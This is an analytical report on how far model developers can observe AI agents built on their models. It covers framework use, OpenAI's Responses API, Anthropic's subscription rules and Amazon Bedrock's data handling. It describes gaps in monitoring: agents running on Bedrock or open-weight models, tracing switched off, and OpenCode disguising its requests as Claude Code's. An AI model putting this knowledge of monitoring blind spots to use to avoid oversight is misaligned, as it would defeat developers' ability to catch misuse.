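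Even an accurate count of frameworks wouldn't show how much model developers can see. An agent built with LangChain can use a developer's hosted search, while one built with OpenAI's Agents SDK can run on a competitor's model with tracing switched off. Download counts have the same problem, and automated testing can inflate them because a company's test server may download a library every time it checks a program. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) found that a framework's popularity on GitHub did not reliably predict its use in real projects, and gave BabyAGI as an example of attention without lasting adoption.

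Interviews give more direct evidence of what companies run. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025 whose agents were in production or pilot use. Seventeen had written their own code around direct API calls, and three used outside frameworks. In a separate survey covering 86 deployed agents, 61 percent used a framework, and LangChain and LangGraph were the most common at 25 percent. The results differ partly because the samples do. Pan and colleagues began their interviews with large technology companies they already knew, and they caution against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

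"Direct API calls" could also mean calls to either Chat Completions or the Responses API. A team that wrote its own scaffold might use all of OpenAI's hosted tools or none of them.

Framework counts miss some major agents. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined about four million lines of source code from eleven coding agents and found no agent framework in the code that runs any of them in production. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, uses neither of Google's two frameworks. A count of development kits would also leave out people who use Claude Code as a finished product, although Anthropic can follow those sessions from beginning to end.

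### What brings builders across

Builders have little reason to switch to the developers' interfaces for the agent loop alone, because it is short and easy to write. One of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had written its own version of ReAct. Others needed to connect agents to their companies' own systems, or worked under security rules that prohibited certain outside libraries. Two had replaced frameworks such as CrewAI with their own code. Hosted tools save much more work, since a search engine or a secure sandbox is far harder to build than a loop.

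Another reason to use the Responses API is better results. OpenAI says the API made o3 and o4-mini more capable and cheaper to run by preserving their reasoning between tool calls. Its change log also lists three GPT-6 Astra features for the Responses API but not for Chat Completions: the model can keep working while it waits for the builder's function, take new instructions in the middle of a response, and run in a faster mode.

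OpenAI also requires developers to use the Responses API if they want Astra to call tools. The same rule applies to GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model released on 29 September 2026. The change log lists no such condition for GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6.1 Terra, so the rule seems to apply to particular models, not the whole GPT-6 family. In March 2025, OpenAI promised to keep adding new models to Chat Completions when their abilities didn't depend on built-in tools or several model calls. But Astra can't call tools there, so it is of little use to most agents.

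Product closures have pushed builders both toward and away from the developers' own interfaces. When OpenAI shut down the Assistants API, it directed builders to the Responses API, but ending hosted prompts and Agent Builder moved configuration back into builders' own code. In the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, a builder who had moved all his settings into his own database wrote that he could now change providers easily. Another planned to look for a provider with a more stable policy. A developer that closes a product to simplify its range can therefore lose traffic that it used to see.

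### Claude subscriptions in outside software

Anthropic sells Claude mainly through its API, where customers pay by the token, and through subscriptions with a fixed price and usage limits. The fixed price gives heavy users of agents a reason to prefer a subscription. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, let them run it on a subscription by sending requests that identified it as Claude Code.

In January 2026, Anthropic blocked OpenCode from disguising its requests as Claude Code's. According to VentureBeat, Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said unauthorised scaffolds caused bugs and unusual patterns of use that Anthropic couldn't properly diagnose. Many users suspected the reason was cost. One pointed out that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 worth of tokens at API prices, while the subscription cost $200. Shihipar's explanation concerns visibility, but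 for finding faults rather than misuse. The disguise could also have distorted Anthropic's records if the company counted OpenCode's requests as Claude Code's.

The rules then changed several times:

- On 4 April, Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their plans with OpenClaw and similar programs. VentureBeat linked this to caching, the reuse of text a model has already processed, which Anthropic had designed its own tools to do as often as possible.
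- In May, it announced that outside tools could return, but with a separate monthly credit. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) noted that Anthropic had been struggling to maintain enough computing capacity.
- On 15 June, it paused that plan. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* says the Agent SDK and outside apps would still draw on subscribers' ordinary limits.
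- On 7 October, it added monthly API credits to some plans, which builders can spend on agents that use an API key. Use of the Agent SDK by signed-in subscribers continued to count against their plans.

Anthropic's terms are stricter for companies than the June notice might suggest. As of November 2026, a company building a product on Claude should use an API key or a supported cloud. The terms don't allow it to offer its customers a Claude.ai login or route their requests through individual subscriptions. Users may, however, sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code with their own subscription, even when another company hosts it.

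These terms favour Claude Code, the product Anthropic can observe best, without banning outside scaffolds. A builder can still run LangChain on Claude with an API key, and Anthropic still receives every prompt. But the terms may also send some users to competitors, where Anthropic can't observe them at all. After the January block, OpenCode's creator said he would work with OpenAI so that people could use their Codex subscriptions inside OpenCode. In May, OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex.

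### Better products, lock-in or safety

OpenAI said it released these products because builders needed help making agents work. In March 2025, Olivier Godement, then OpenAI's head of product for its platform, told VentureBeat that OpenAI "isn't going to build every agent". His colleague Nikunj Handa said the Responses API gave developers "more visibility into what the model is doing". Handa was describing a way for OpenAI's customers to understand and fix the agents they built.

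The products support this explanation. Structured Outputs fixed a fault that builders had complained about for a year, and hosted search saved them from running their own. OpenAI also replaced the Assistants API after finding that few builders liked its design.

A second explanation is lock-in, which makes it hard for customers to leave. The Information's *AI Agenda* described the October 2025 launch of Agent Builder as an attempt to draw customers away from Anthropic and Google, under a headline saying OpenAI was making it harder to switch models. Godement had told VentureBeat, "We don't want to force anyone to use only OpenAI models," and the Agents SDK works with competitors' models. But the hosted features are less portable. A builder can copy messages to another company's model, but not the encrypted reasoning or the compacted history that only OpenAI can read.

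Switching providers would take some work anyway. The builder who moved his settings into a database warned another forum user that changing to Gemini would mean learning a new kit, handling function calls differently and adjusting every prompt. OpenAI's decision to close Agent Builder within 14 months is also evidence against a deliberate plan to trap customers in it. OpenAI most likely wanted useful products that would also keep customers on its platform. Stored conversations serve both aims, so it had little reason to choose between them.

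There is much less evidence that safety monitoring motivated the change. When OpenAI released computer use in 2025, it described safety work as a way to reduce the new product's risks, not as the reason for offering it. In its announcements of function calling, the Responses API and the Agents SDK, it didn't say that the new interfaces would help it catch misuse. By September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring for misaligned agents did depend on the interface, but the change log still listed that monitoring separately from the rule about tool calling. OpenAI seems to have built session records for commercial and technical reasons and found a safety use for them later. The original motive doesn't affect how useful those records are to an investigator.

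### Open-weight models and mixtures of models

When a builder runs an open-weight (downloadable) model on its own equipment, the company that trained the model receives no prompts. Three of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used open models, for reasons that included the cost of running a closed model at high volume and regulations that prevented them from sharing sensitive data. The other 17 used closed models, which suggests that most production agents in 2025 still sent their text to a company that hosted the model. Twenty teams are too few to estimate a market share, though, and the teams with the most sensitive data may have been the least willing to give interviews.

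Agents that use several models are more common. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 59 percent of the deployed agents used more than one model, but only 22 respondents answered that question. Half of the 20 interviewed teams combined models. Some sent simple subtasks to a cheaper model or added a speech model, and others kept an old version of a model running because a newer one had broken their agent.

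An agent can use several models from the same developer. A builder might send easy questions to GPT-6 Luna and hard ones to GPT-6 Astra, both of which are OpenAI models. The 59 percent is therefore an upper limit, within that small sample, on the share of agents that divided their work between developers.

Even a hosted agent service can run partly outside the developer's systems. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) introduced a private beta that lets customers run Managed Agents in their own cloud or on premises. OpenAI's Agents API already lets builders supply the sandbox. Businesses evidently want a ready-made agent without giving up control of where it runs.

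### Who monitors on Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock, the model service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), can look like a model developer's own interface, but the developer has no access to what passes through it.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 became available on Amazon Bedrock in June 2026, where builders use them through the Responses API. InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reported that prices matched OpenAI's own and that purchases counted toward customers' existing AWS spending commitments, which gave companies with such commitments a reason to buy there. But AWS runs this version of the API, and OpenAI's *Responses API support on Amazon Bedrock* explains that OpenAI's hosted API "is not in the request path". Builders can therefore use the format OpenAI recommends, including stored responses, without sending OpenAI any text.

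The arrangement for Claude was different at first. When Claude Fable 5 launched on Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to agree to share their data with Anthropic. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic would have access to inputs and outputs, and that people could review flagged content. Chris Farris, a security researcher at Securosis, objected that this turned Bedrock into "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features". He wrote that regulated businesses and European organisations used Bedrock because the model's developer didn't get their data.

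AWS no longer shares that content. The old sharing option still exists as a setting, but AWS's *Data retention* says that choosing it doesn't send anything to the model's developer. By late November 2026, AWS did the monitoring itself:

| Model on Bedrock | What AWS keeps to detect abuse | Who may review it | Content sent to the model's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's closed models | Traffic flagged by a classifier, for up to 30 days | Automated systems | None |
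| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | All traffic, for up to 30 days | Automated systems and AWS staff | None |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | Nobody, after the request | None |

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists exceptions, including zero data retention for some customers and separate checks for child sexual abuse material. AWS can suspend a customer that breaks the rules. AWS's promise covers the content of requests and responses, so it is unclear whether AWS would warn Anthropic or OpenAI about a suspicious account.

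Agents on Bedrock are still monitored, but their records are separate from the ones Anthropic and OpenAI hold. If an attacker runs half of a campaign on Claude through Bedrock and half through Anthropic's API, neither AWS nor Anthropic has the whole pattern unless they share information. OpenAI's misalignment monitor also can't examine a Bedrock request that never reaches OpenAI, so AWS would have to run any equivalent check.

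None of these sources gives Bedrock's share of agent activity. If Farris is right about why customers choose Bedrock, the traffic missing from developers' records comes disproportionately from regulated businesses. Most of these businesses are unlikely to be attackers, but their agents may have access to medical records or payment systems. A developer that studies only its own API would know little about some of the customers whose agents could do the most damage by mistake.

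### Did agents multiply faster than the view of them?

Hosted tools and ready-made kits make agents easier to build. If the number of agents grew faster than AI developers' ability to observe them, these tools could have increased the amount of agent activity that the developers didn't see.

A developer can truthfully report better coverage even as the number of agents without full records grows. Suppose 100 agents use a developer's models, and 10 of them run through an interface that records whole sessions. Easier tools then increase the total to 400, with 120 on that interface. The share with full records has risen from 10 to 30 percent, but the number without them has risen from 90 to 280.

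In Stack Overflow's surveys, the share of respondents using agents at work rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 59 percent in April 2026, and daily use rose from 14 to 37 percent. The increase may be partly an effect of who answered. The share who used no AI-assisted technology at all also rose, from 14 to 21 percent, which suggests that the two surveys reached different kinds of people. But counting users understates the growth in activity. Axios noted that a person might send dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can make thousands of requests.

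That growth is harder to attribute to first-party kits. Models improved over the same period, and Godement himself considered reasoning models critical to making agents possible. Builders would probably have made many of the new agents anyway, using LangChain or their own code. The surveys can't separate the agents that exist because of OpenAI's tools from those that merely use them.

A developer already receives the prompts of any agent that calls its API directly, whoever wrote the agent's scaffold. In the example, the 280 agents without full records still send their text to the developer, whose automated checks can examine each request. But the developer has no dependable way to connect those requests and too few reviewers to keep up with the volume. The campaign against Vietnamese infrastructure went on for nine months even though Anthropic was receiving the attackers' requests.

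The reply doesn't work for agents on Bedrock or on open-weight models, because the developer never receives their prompts. OpenAI's software contributes to the growth in such agents. Its Agents SDK is free, and VentureBeat noted at launch that builders could use it with open models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Meta. If they do so and turn off tracing, OpenAI cannot see the agents its SDK helped them build.
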